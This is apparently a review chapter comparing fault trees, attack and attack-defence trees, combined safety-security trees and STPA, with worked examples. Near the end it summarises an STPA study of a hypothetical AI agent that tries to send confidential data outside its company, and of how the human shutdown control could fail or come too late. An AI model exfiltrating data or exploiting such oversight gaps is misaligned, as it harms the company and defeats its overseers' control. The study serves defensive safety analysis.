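Later extensions to the two kinds of tree differ more than the basic forms do. Budde and colleagues list spare parts and repairs among the additions to fault trees, and defences among the additions to attack trees. An attack-defence tree has a gate that joins an attack to a defence and blocks the attack if the defence is active. The attacker may be able to disable the defence.

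*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of someone stealing a user's data. The thief needs both the user's credentials and the decryption key, and can get the credentials through blackmail, phishing, a software vulnerability or weak access control. Training can prevent the phishing, and regular updates fix the software and the access control, but nothing in the tree prevents blackmail. The thief can also stop the updates by hijacking DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses.

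Defending the credentials is therefore not enough to keep the data safe, however much the defender spends. The defender has to protect the key, the other input to the AND gate.

Earlier research usually gave costs only to the attacker's steps. Copae and colleagues also give costs to the defences, and calculate how far each defence budget can raise the cost of the cheapest attack. In an example about stealing money, the cheapest attack costs 90 if the defender spends nothing. Spending 30 on defence raises this to 150, and spending more raises it to 165. Each time, the defence blocks the cheapest route and the attacker moves to the next cheapest. If the attacker would spend up to 120, the defender should spend only 30.

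### Steps in order

A sequential AND gate requires its steps to succeed in a fixed order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a pickpocket who relies on luck. The theft works if the pickpocket is already walking beside the victim when a traffic accident happens, but not if the accident comes first.

Requiring the steps to happen in order doesn't change the cost, since the attacker pays for every step either way, but it can change the time. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to switch off an alarm and 15 to quiet a dog. Two burglars working at once need 15 minutes. If the dog is behind a door that opens only after the alarm is off, they need 25. If a guard passes every 20 minutes, the extra time might determine whether the guard catches them.

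Fault trees have a similar gate, the priority AND, where the event above occurs only if the failures happen in a particular order. According to Budde and colleagues, the sequential gate forces the events into an order, while the priority gate only tests whether they happened in that order. This affects the probability, because if two identical parts both fail independently, they do so in the harmful order half the time, whereas an attacker who knows that order can follow it every time.

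Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extended the bottom-up method to sequential gates by adding a third operation. The extended method works if no branches share a leaf. They left trees with both sequential gates and shared leaves as an open problem, because a binary decision diagram does not record the order of the steps.

### Can an attack have a probability?

In *Fault trees for security system design and analysis* (2003), Brooke and Paige adopted much of the fault-tree method for security, including the No Miracles Rule. But they thought that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events" (quoted by Kordy and colleagues). They recommended using the tree to find out how a system could fail, without calculating how likely it was to fail.

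Other researchers calculated probabilities anyway. Jürgenson describes a method by Fovino and colleagues that applies the usual fault-tree formulas to attacks. The difficulty is estimating the probabilities that go into the formulas. An analyst needs to know how likely a step is to work if someone tries it, and how likely anyone is to try it. A company can estimate the first for phishing by sending its staff fake emails and counting the clicks, but there is no similar test for the second. Jürgenson also cites Verendel's survey of 90 papers on measuring security published between 1981 and 2008. Only 26 included any empirical study, and Verendel concluded that the idea that security can be quantified was still a weak hypothesis.

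The strongest defence of probabilities came from research on terrorism. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorist attacks and engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers can react to the estimate. Suppose an attacker learns how a defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker might avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. Only the third then has any chance of happening. In a separate rejoinder, Brown and Cox (2011) point out that a random guess can be more accurate than an estimate that the adversary uses in this way.

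Even the probability that an attack works can depend on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox describe attackers who wait until their chances are good enough. If a guard falls asleep one night in twenty, a burglar who picks a night at random has a 5% chance of finding him asleep, but a burglar who watches the building first can wait until the guard is asleep.

Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. Using a conventional analysis, the defender would expect the attacker to choose B, since it is more likely to succeed, and would defend only against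 B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will learn it would not and switch to A.

The expected number of deaths follows from these figures. In the last row, the attacker can research both attacks and chooses A if both would work.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
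| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is to defend against both. If the attacker in fact knows no more than the defender, this choice raises expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

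## Can one tree give both safety and security requirements?

In the tree for the train doors, one leaf is a crash of the software that reads the pressure sensor. A programming mistake or an intruder on the train's network could cause the crash, and the door would close on the passenger either way. If safety engineers study only the mistakes and security engineers only the intruders, each team may write requirements that conflict with the other's. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review of 33 publications by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, gives the example of encrypting a message for security, which takes time and may delay the message past its safety deadline.

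### Joining the trees

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of tree is to attach an attack tree under a basic event of a fault tree. For example, "the software crashes" becomes an OR gate whose inputs are a programming mistake and the attacker's goal of crashing the software. Fovino and colleagues proposed this in 2009. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, a survey of 14 methods, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out that the combined tree can show an attack causing a failure but not a failure serving as a step in an attack. The method also assumes that the attacker wants the system to fail. That assumption doesn't fit a thief who sets off a fire alarm to release a door lock, because the thief wants what is behind the door.

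Component fault trees give each component its own small tree, which can have several top events that feed into the trees of other components. Steiner and Liggesmeyer (2013), in *Combination of Safety and Security Analysis*, search these trees for events that an attacker could also cause, especially in components that communicate with the outside, and add each attack under an OR gate.

The example is a cruise control system in a car that follows another car. The car in front reports its speed and distance by radio, and the top event is a collision between the cars. The analysis found 82 minimal cut sets. Of these, 14 have only one event, usually an attack such as tampering with the reported speed. Of the other 68, which have two events each, 26 combine two failures, 12 combine two attacks, and 30 combine a failure with an attack. The following car also measures the distance itself, so one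 false distance is not enough to cause a crash. But the car cannot check the reported speed, which suggests a requirement for a second source of speed data.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer give failures a probability but rate attacks only as low, medium or high, because they have no data on how often attacks happen. A cut set that contains both failures and attacks gets both values, so some sets can't be ranked against each other. For example, one set has a failure probability of 0.017 and a medium attack rating, while another has a probability of 0.001 and a high rating.

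A mixed cut set can't be more likely than the failure in it, however determined the attacker is. For example, if a saboteur covers the camera on the train doors, the doors still trap only about 1 in 50,000 of the people they close on, because the pressure system rarely fails. Steiner and Liggesmeyer therefore recommend adding components so that an attack can succeed only if something also fails. This works only if the attacker can't cause that failure too.

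*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) lets failures and attack steps mix anywhere in the tree. Its attack-fault trees include sequential AND gates, gates for spare parts, and a profile of the attacker's resources and skills. A program translates the tree into timed automata, which are models of how a system changes state over time, and simulates them many times. The simulations can estimate, for example, how likely an attack is to succeed within a given budget. *Uniform analysis of fault trees through model transformations* (2017) provides a common format for fault trees, attack trees and their combinations, with translations between them.

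### The locked door

A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues use this standard example to compare the methods. A simplified tree looks like this:

- The house fails to protect the people in it (OR)
  - Someone is trapped in a fire (AND)
    - F: a fire breaks out
    - L: the door is locked
  - A burglar gets in (OR)
    - The burglar walks in (AND)
      - B: a burglar comes to the door
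      - U: the door is unlocked
    - The burglar breaks in (AND)
      - B: a burglar comes to the door
      - K: the burglar can break the lock

The minimal cut sets are {F, L}, {B, U} and {B, K}. The first two conflict because the door is always either locked (L) or unlocked (U). A fire (F) is enough to cause the top event when the door is locked, and a burglar (B) is enough when it is unlocked.

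An ordinary fault-tree program treats L and U as unrelated leaves. Swapping the gates gives four path sets: {F, B}, {F, U, K}, {L, B} and {L, U, K}. The last set is impossible to satisfy because it requires that the door is never locked and never unlocked, as well as that no burglar can break the lock. Yet it looks the most practical, since it doesn't require the owner to prevent fires or burglars.

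Component fault trees can include a NOT gate, so the analyst can replace U with "not L". The tree is then non-coherent, like the earlier one for the gas leak, and breaking one cut set can complete another. It also gains the cut set {F, B}, because a fire and a burglary together cause the top event whether or not the door is locked. Kolb and colleagues found the same problem when they modelled a door that opens in a fire and locks against burglars. The door could meet both requirements only if fires and burglaries never coincided, which they consider unrealistic. A burglar could also set off the fire detector to open the door.

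A better solution is a latch that opens from the inside without a key. The leaves become "locked from the inside" and "unlocked from the outside", which are not opposites, so one door can avoid both.

A single top event also has the problem of counting a burglary and a death in a fire as the same. Suppose that in a given year the chance of a fire with someone inside is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a burglar coming to the door is 1 in 100, and one burglar in ten can break the lock. The top event then has a probability of about 0.002 if the door is always locked and 0.01 if it never is. Locking the door therefore looks better, but an owner who considers being trapped in a fire more than nine times as bad as a burglary should leave it unlocked. A separate top event for each kind of harm would make this trade-off visible.

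### How the requirements affect each other

Kriaa and colleagues named four relations between safety and security requirements, which Kolb and colleagues then defined for trees.

| Relation | Between the requirements | In the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One can hold only if the other does | One event is enough to cause the other |
| Mutual reinforcement | Meeting either one makes a breach of the other less harmful | Two events appear only together in cut sets, usually under the same AND gate |
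| Antagonism, or conflict | Meeting one breaks the other | An event contributes to one kind of harm, and its opposite to another |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | The events are statistically independent, and neither reinforces the other |

Safety requirements can depend on security requirements. For example, keeping a sensor's software running depends on keeping out intruders who could crash it. The two can also reinforce each other. In a chemical plant where an intruder's false command bursts a tank only if the relief valve is also stuck, a reliable valve limits the harm an intruder can do, and a secure network makes a stuck valve less dangerous. Conflicts are common in hospitals, where a password protects a patient's records but can delay a doctor in an emergency.

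Only five of the 14 methods can express all four relations. Attack-fault trees are one of the five, but they have no NOT gate, so to model the door, the analyst has to set the probability of one leaf to zero whenever its opposite is active. Kolb and colleagues call this somewhat artificial.

### Starting from the attacker's goals

Someone still has to identify the attacks. *On Computer-Aided Techniques for Supporting Safety and Security Co-Engineering* (Kondeva, Cârlan and colleagues, 2019) proposes building attack trees automatically from fault trees and other safety documents, which already list the hazards that attackers must not be able to trigger. This method does not cover harms missing from the safety analysis, which may include theft.

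*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) starts from the security goals. The analyst negates a goal to get an "anti-goal", something an attacker might want, and asks who would benefit from it, why they would want it and how they could achieve it. Asking why can reveal larger aims and other ways to achieve them. The analyst keeps asking how until they reach the leaves of the tree, which are either things the attacker can do or weaknesses in the software.

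Thinking about who might want an event to happen can change how likely it seems. An analyst studying ground-collision avoidance in an air traffic control system might dismiss the possibility of several planes hitting neighbouring buildings at almost the same time. Van Lamsweerde notes that an analyst who considers terrorists might reach a very different conclusion.

In his web-banking example, the goal is that no unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. The anti-goal is that a thief knows both. A thief who has one of the two needs to find the other, so there are two ways to proceed:

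- Take a known account number and try PINs until one matches.
- Take a PIN and try account numbers until one matches.

Banks usually prevent a thief from trying many PINs on one account by allowing only a few attempts, such as three. This doesn't stop a thief who tries one PIN on each of many accounts. If PINs have four digits and are evenly distributed, a thief who does this on 10,000 accounts can expect to get into one of them. Researchers had already reported a real attack of this kind.

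The bank therefore needs one requirement that prevents repeated guesses of the PIN for a single account, and another that prevents someone from trying the same PIN on many accounts. Van Lamsweerde lists other ways to respond to a leaf, such as hiding the weakness from the attacker, giving the task to a less vulnerable component, or accepting the attack and limiting its effects.

Each new requirement can have anti-goals of its own. For example, if three wrong PINs block an account, a vandal can lock customers out. Van Lamsweerde leaves open when this cycle should end. He had tried the method on only four cases, but it found flaws that matched reported attacks on a company that sold CDs online. Anyone could read a customer's order by guessing its number, and the company displayed order numbers in its web addresses.

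### Specifying an intrusion detector

Some weaknesses are in software already in wide use, so engineers may have to settle for detecting attacks. In *A Software Fault Tree Approach to Requirements Analysis*, Helmer, Wong and colleagues (2002) used fault trees to specify an intrusion detector. They aimed to make sure that the top event never happened undetected, rather than to prevent it. A single tree for all intrusions would have been unmanageable, so they divided intrusions into seven stages, from finding a target to using the captured computer to attack others.

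Each minimal cut set describes an intrusion that the detector should recognise, and its leaves show what the detector has to monitor. In one attack, the intruder uses a file server to reach a second computer that trusts the server. The intruder uploads a file of commands, tells the server to send its next download to the second computer, and requests the file. The second computer then runs the commands as if a trusted user had typed them.

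To recognise this attack, the detector must monitor both the file-server session and the connections to the second computer, and compare them. Helmer and colleagues also used the cut set to decide where to intervene. Breaking the connection between the two computers seemed most practical, because acting at other steps would have been too difficult, disrupted legitimate users or come too late.

The detector needs at least one observable event from every cut set, but some attacks, such as passive eavesdropping on passwords, leave no trace. The trees also covered only known kinds of intrusion, and the detector raised many false alarms without details of the particular network.

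### Adding defences to a satellite service

*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) puts failures, attacks and defences in the same tree. A defence acts through an inhibition gate, which blocks an event as long as the defence works. If a component failure can disable the defence, the cut set remains, with that failure added as an extra event.

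Soltani and colleagues applied the method to a cloud service that the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies is developing to send commands to satellites and receive their data. The top event is that the service fails to do this correctly and reliably. They list 22 cut sets and the defences that remove each one. A single defence removes ten of the cut sets. Six have no defence, and five of them consist of a single event, such as malware, so they are the obvious places to add requirements. The study gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which of the six is most urgent.

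Soltani and colleagues highlight a cut set that mixes failures and attacks. Its events are labelled Pass, Uname and HE, and multi-factor authentication removes it. But they also list HE as a cut set by itself, with no defence. If the label means the same event in both places, the larger set is not minimal, and HE would cause the top event with or without the authentication.

### Generating trees for a drone

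A software update can introduce new weaknesses and make a hand-drawn tree out of date. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, therefore developed SAFT-GT, a set of programs that generates attack-fault trees from a running system. They tested it on a drone that receives its route over Wi-Fi, with the drone flying into a person as one of the hazards. It works like this:

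1. A safety engineer draws a fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause, such as the loss of control messages.
2. SAFT-GT finds out which software components exchange data and which libraries they use. The engineer may have to fill in some details.
3. It searches public databases for known vulnerabilities in those libraries and turns them into attack trees.
4. It attaches the attack trees to the marked events, using hand-written fragments for the steps in between.
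5. Another program calculates the average time until the hazard occurs.

In the test, SAFT-GT found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. The tree for injuring a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. The whole process took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching, and the final calculation took less than 4 seconds. But 6 of the 11 generated attack trees came from a text search that is prone to false matches. The researchers kept these to show that SAFT-GT could handle large trees.

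Seven researchers assessed SAFT-GT at a workshop after seeing presentations about it, but they had not used it. As a group, they had a stronger background in safety than in security. Six rated SAFT-GT relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral.

The probabilities come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely someone is to exploit a given vulnerability. SAFT-GT assumes that attacks succeed at a constant rate and that the probability of success within 30 days equals the score, *p*. The daily rate is therefore −ln(1 − *p*) / 30. For a score of 0.1, this is about 0.0035, or one successful attack every 285 days on average.

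The score reflects exploitation anywhere in the world, though, not attacks on this drone. Pekaric and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare versions of the same system. Even these comparisons can be misleading, because a library with no recorded vulnerabilities gets no attack tree. Replacing a well-studied library with an obscure one could therefore improve the result without making the drone any safer.

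### What the combined trees still leave out

A 2021 survey by Kolb and colleagues found that the 14 methods combined existing gates and measures, and that none introduced a new kind of gate or a new measure for the interaction between safety and security. Researchers had hardly studied the trade-offs between safety and security, and had tried the methods only on small or medium-sized examples. The largest attack-fault tree in the survey had 24 gates.

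A later paper, *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024), partly addresses the point about trade-offs. It gives a fast way to calculate a Pareto front, here the set of attacks that an attacker can't improve on without paying more. It keeps the safety and security measures separate instead of combining them into one number. The table below applies the idea to the train doors, with invented costs.

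| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Chance of trapping a person in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 8 million |
| Cover the camera | $500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Disable the pressure sensor | $2,000 | 1 in 900 |
| Both | $2,500 | Certain |

If disabling the sensor cost only $400, covering the camera alone would no longer be on the list, because the attacker could do more harm for less money. The railway can use the list to write a requirement that covers both safety and security, such as "no attack that costs less than $2,000 can raise the chance above 1 in 10,000".

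There has been less progress on the other gaps. SAFT-GT's largest tree has 814 gates, but it comes from a laboratory drone and may include many false matches. The inhibition gate in the satellite study resembles the gate that attack-defence trees already used to block attacks.

Conflicts like the one over the locked door are still easy to miss. A Pareto front shows the attacker's trade-offs, not the owner's. The satellite study lists the cut sets that each defence removes, but not any that the defence might add. Multi-factor authentication, for example, could stop an operator who has lost a phone from sending an urgent command to a satellite in trouble.

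## How much do trees miss, and does STPA find it?

Analysts can overlook more than conflicts between requirements. They can't count the causes missing from a tree by looking at it, but they can indirectly estimate how much is missing by comparing the results of several teams that analyse the same system separately. If one team lists a cause that another does not, the second team either ruled it out or missed it.

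### Separate teams, same plant

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of these comparisons for the nuclear industry. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences. The exercises used real plants. In the one on common-cause failures, for example, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

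The exercise on human error is especially useful because the organisers removed possible reasons for disagreement one at a time. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that fifteen teams took part across its stages. One task was to estimate how often staff would make mistakes while testing and maintaining the feedwater systems of a German reactor. All the teams got the same written procedures, control panel descriptions and video of the work.

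In the first round, the teams used their own methods. They broke the job down so differently that their results were almost impossible to compare.

For the second round, the organisers gave all the teams the same two errors to analyse and told them which methods to use. One of the errors was leaving venting valves open after a test. The estimates still varied widely, partly because the teams divided the errors into different steps and disagreed about whether someone would catch the mistake in time.

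In the last round, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of a single error except for the numbers. The estimates were closer together but still differed considerably. The teams took standard error rates from a set of tables, and they often chose different entries or even different tables.

So the teams disagreed about both the breakdown and the numbers. The breakdown matters more for deriving requirements, because a wrong probability may make a requirement too strict or too lenient, but a missing step leaves no requirement at all. Adding detail did not solve this problem, as the most finely divided analyses tended to overlook the most important errors.

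These were breakdowns of human tasks, which may be harder to agree on than failures of pumps and valves. But teams that analysed chemical plants also disagreed. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviews exercises in which teams with the same source data estimated how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by a factor of a million. The teams could choose their own methods, so their trees account for only part of the disagreement.

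Analysts do better when they already know which error to look for. Boring and colleagues describe a test by Kirwan in which 30 experienced analysts estimated the rates of 30 errors. Nearly all the true rates came from real plants or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. But the test left out mistakes in diagnosing an accident, and the analysts did not have to find the errors themselves.

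Comparing teams gives only a minimum for what they miss, because a cause that every team overlooked does not show up as a disagreement. Comparing trees with real accidents would be better, but the accidents that matter most are rare. Rae and colleagues point out that if an analysis predicts one accident in a million years at a plant, 40 years without one is negligible evidence that the prediction is right. Even if accidents were a thousand times more likely than predicted, the plant would have a 96% chance of having none in those 40 years.

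Rae and colleagues searched for direct evidence and found very little. One source claimed that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude", but they traced this to a hypothetical remark in an earlier work. They conclude that the numbers from such analyses are not accurate enough to rely on. They still think a good analysis probably helps people design safer systems, and they suggest that several analyses of the same system might be worth paying for, because each team may find a danger that the others missed, even if their totals disagree wildly.

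### Completeness uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish three reasons a result may be wrong. The model's input numbers may be wrong (parameter uncertainty), the model may represent the system badly (modelling uncertainty), or something may be missing from the model (completeness uncertainty).

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues tried to measure these separately in a later exercise on an ammonia storage plant (*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*). All the teams identified the most severe accidents, but each team also had scenarios that others lacked. The organisers then chose 11 scenarios for everyone to analyse. For one of them, the rupture of a pressurised tank, some teams' estimates differed by more than a factor of ten.

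The organisers could not tell how much of this came from the models. They would have had to give every team the same inputs, but the teams had broken the rupture down into basic events that only partly overlapped. The organisers concluded that it is hardly possible to separate completeness uncertainty from modelling uncertainty.

NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment, divides completeness uncertainty into causes that analysts know about but leave out and causes they don't know about. For a known cause, analysts can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the risk and check that it is small enough to ignore, but they may still disagree about the answer. For example, in some European risk assessments, water leaking from the bottom of a boiling-water reactor dominates the risk while the reactor is shut down for maintenance,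 but in others the analysts screened this leak out.

Analysts can't make a pessimistic estimate for a cause they don't know about. Nuclear engineers therefore add safety margins and several layers of protection, so the plant's safety does not depend on the tree being complete. This is also a reason to be careful about removing a safeguard that appears unnecessary in the tree, since it may protect against a cause the tree omits.

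The group that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1978 accepted that fault trees can never be mathematically complete. It asked for reasonable assurance that any omissions contributed little to the risk. This is a fairer test for learned components than completeness.

### Why software was already difficult

Fault trees were hard to apply to ordinary software long before trained models. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by running a hundred pumps until they wear out. Software does not wear out. Any mistake in it is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever an input or situation triggers that mistake.

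Suppose the program that reads the pressure sensor on the train doors counts tenths of a second, and crashes when its counter overflows past 65,535, after about 1 hour and 49 minutes. Restarting the program every hour prevents this crash, but if staff leave it running all day, it crashes every time. A thousand one-hour tests would not trigger the crash, and a second copy started at the same moment would crash at the same time as the first.

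The failure rate of such a program therefore depends on how people use it. Engineers call the distribution of inputs that a component receives in use its operational profile. The figure of 0.00001 for a software crash in the train-door tree makes sense only for a particular profile, and a new timetable could change that profile.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a software failure. The tree for the train doors, for example, has no leaf for a program that keeps running but sends a wrong report. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, note that there is limited guidance on which software failure modes to consider. One method, called SHARD, gives the analyst five words to apply to each message that a program sends:

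- Omission: the message never arrives.
- Commission: a message arrives when there should be none.
- Early: the message arrives too soon.
- Late: the message arrives too late.
- Value: the message contains the wrong information.

An analyst who tried "value" on the sensor's report would have found the missing leaf. But the words don't show what would make the program send a wrong report. Fenn and colleagues expect that machine learning may need additional words.

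### Drawing the tree inside the program

Nancy Leveson and Peter Harvey proposed a way to find those causes in *Analyzing Software Safety* (1983). Their software fault trees continue a system's fault tree into the program. The analyst assumes the program has produced a dangerous output and works backwards through the code to find how it could have done so.

Suppose the program for the train doors has two rules. If the sensor reads more than 50 newtons, the door reopens. Otherwise, it keeps closing. The dangerous output is "keep closing" while a passenger is in the way. Only the second rule gives that output, so the sensor's reading must have been 50 newtons or less. The analyst now looks for ways this could happen with someone in the doorway:

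- The program keeps closing the door on a passenger, because the reading is 50 newtons or less (OR)
  - The passenger presses on the door with 50 newtons or less
  - The reading is too low for the force on the door
  - The program uses an old reading from before the passenger touched the door

The first cause can occur without any part breaking. It leads to a requirement for a lower threshold, and the third cause leads to a limit on how old a reading can be. Some branches end in a contradiction, such as a reading that would have to be both above and below 50. The program can't follow those paths, so the analyst drops them.

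This takes much less work than checking that a program is correct in every respect, because the analyst follows only the paths that lead to a dangerous output. But the analyst has to be able to read the program's rules, and a trained model has no rule about 50 newtons to work back from.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson later came to think the problem went beyond software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can happen even if every component does what its designers specified. One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had followed an instruction to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant.

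One day, a catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. In response, it sounded the alarm and left the controls unchanged, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

The computer followed its instructions, and the relief valve opened as it should. An analyst who asked how each part could fail would not find this accident, and making the parts more reliable would not prevent it.

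A defender of fault trees can reply that nothing prevents an analyst from putting this accident in a tree:

- The reactor overheats (AND)
  - The catalyst has gone in and the cooling water is still low
  - The computer freezes the controls (AND)
    - A fault signal arrives
    - The instructions are to freeze the controls after any fault signal

Fault trees have always covered more than broken parts. The 1981 *Handbook* includes command faults, and the tree for the train doors has leaves for poor lighting and careless use of the override. The rule about immediate causes could also lead an analyst to this accident. The immediate cause of the low flow is that the computer did not increase it, and one explanation is that it was instructed not to.

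This reply is right about what a tree can contain, but Leveson's objection is more convincing as a claim about what analysts are likely to think of. Rae and colleagues compiled a list of flaws in risk assessments from the research literature, published reviews and their own experience. Flaws serious enough to make an assessment invalid include assuming that a system's designed behaviour is safe, and leaving out software or the organisation that runs the system.

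### How STPA works

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands instead of failed components. It has four steps, which the train doors can illustrate.

The analyst begins with the losses people want to avoid, such as an injured passenger, and the hazards that could lead to them. Examples of hazards are a door closing on someone and passengers being unable to leave a burning train. Negating each hazard gives a constraint on the system, much as negating a requirement gives a top event.

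The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The door controller commands the motor and gets information from the camera and pressure sensor. The operator is above the controller and can override it, and the managers who set the timetable are above the operator. A fault tree for the doors could easily leave these managers out.

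Next, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| Command | Not given | Given when it should not be | Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the doors | There is a fire on a train standing at a platform | The train is moving | The train has not quite reached the platform | The doors stop half open during an evacuation |
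| Close the doors | The train is about to leave | Someone is in the doorway | Passengers are still getting off | The motor keeps pushing after a door meets someone |

The tree for "the doors trap a passenger" does not cover the fire, which needs a different top event. In STPA, the analyst considers both hazards when examining the same command, so it is easier to notice that a door that cannot move when its software crashes could be dangerous in a fire.

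Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. The controller's model of the situation may be wrong, which STPA calls a flawed process model. For example, the controller may close the door because it hasn't detected the person in the doorway. An operator can be wrong in the same way. If the sensor often reports obstructions that aren't there, operators may get used to overriding it and eventually do so when a passenger is in the doorway.

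In the original fault tree, the override was a leaf that accounted for 82% of the risk. The STPA scenario leads to a requirement to limit the sensor's false alarms, which the tree did not suggest. An analyst could have found this requirement by breaking down the override further, but nothing in the tree required that.

### Comparing the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail and works forward to the consequences. In the experiment, 21 bachelor's and master's students used the methods to find software safety requirements for a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

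The students found a wider range of safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but STPA took them longer. They did not rate any of the three as significantly easier to understand or use. The wider range of requirements is some support for Leveson's view, although the students were beginners and the systems were small. The experiment also could not show whether the additional requirements would have prevented accidents.

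Participants found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases in two experiments, with 28 and 35 people, reported in *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009). Misuse cases are diagrams of a system's normal uses with hostile users and their actions added. Each participant used both methods.

The advantage was larger in the first experiment, where the participants started from nothing, than in the second, where they received a finished diagram of the system's normal uses. This suggests that an analyst's starting material can matter as well as the method. STPA helps here because its second step produces a diagram to work from. The participants liked the two methods about equally, and liking a method did not mean finding more threats with it, so analysts' preferences are weak evidence of which method works.

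A trial at Google came closer to testing STPA against real events. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of one of the company's services. According to the published account, fixing the defects they identified "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. But an incident's cause is easier to recognise afterwards, and one of the two people who wrote the account also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

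### STPA for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, publish frameworks for how they intend to manage the risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI company that uses a language-model agent for its own research. The agent can read confidential code, run experiments and browse the web, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent.

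Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) for this situation. Mylius listed six kinds of loss to the company and 18 hazards. He examined in detail one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. His control structure included the people who use and supervise the agent as well as the software around it.

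One of the commands is to shut the agent down, which is the job of the team that runs the safeguards. The four ways give four unsafe versions of it:

- The team does not shut the agent down when data is leaking.
- The team shuts it down when nothing has leaked.
- The team shuts it down too late.
- The team keeps it shut down after fixing the problem.

Mylius then looked for reasons a shutdown might come too late. In his scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out data while the agent is doing urgent research. The company is under pressure from competitors, so the team lets the agent finish and watches it more closely, wrongly believing that this is safe enough. The security staff don't have the authority to insist on a shutdown, and the people who do the deciding underestimate the damage a leak would do.

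The alarm and the shutdown mechanism both worked, so making either more reliable would not help. The company could instead let security staff stop the agent without asking the heads of research.

Mylius concludes that STPA found causes that the safety case sketch had not made explicit. He acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. A fault tree could include this cause too. If the top event is "data leaves the company", one branch would be "the team detects the leak and does not stop it", and the lack of authority would be somewhere below that. Nobody drew a fault tree for the same company, so the study does not show that STPA finds more than a tree would. The study also used no information from a real developer, and Mylius recommends a trial inside a company as the next step.

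### What STPA leaves out

STPA can only find unsafe commands from people and machines that are in the diagram. If an analyst forgets that cleaners have a key that closes the train doors, the table will have no row for the key. This omission is no easier to notice than a missing leaf in a tree. Mylius argues that a systematic method can give confidence that a safety case has missed nothing, but STPA can give that confidence only about what the diagram includes. His own diagram omits some protections a real company might have, such as software that blocks confidential data from leaving the network.

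The four ways a command can be unsafe are a useful checklist, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances. For the doors, these might be whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether someone is in the doorway and whether there is a fire. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations, and an analyst can check every command in each one. But if nobody thinks to ask whether there is ice on the door, none of the 16 checks will cover it. The last step, finding scenarios, is even more open-ended because there is no limit to the reasons a person or program might be wrong.

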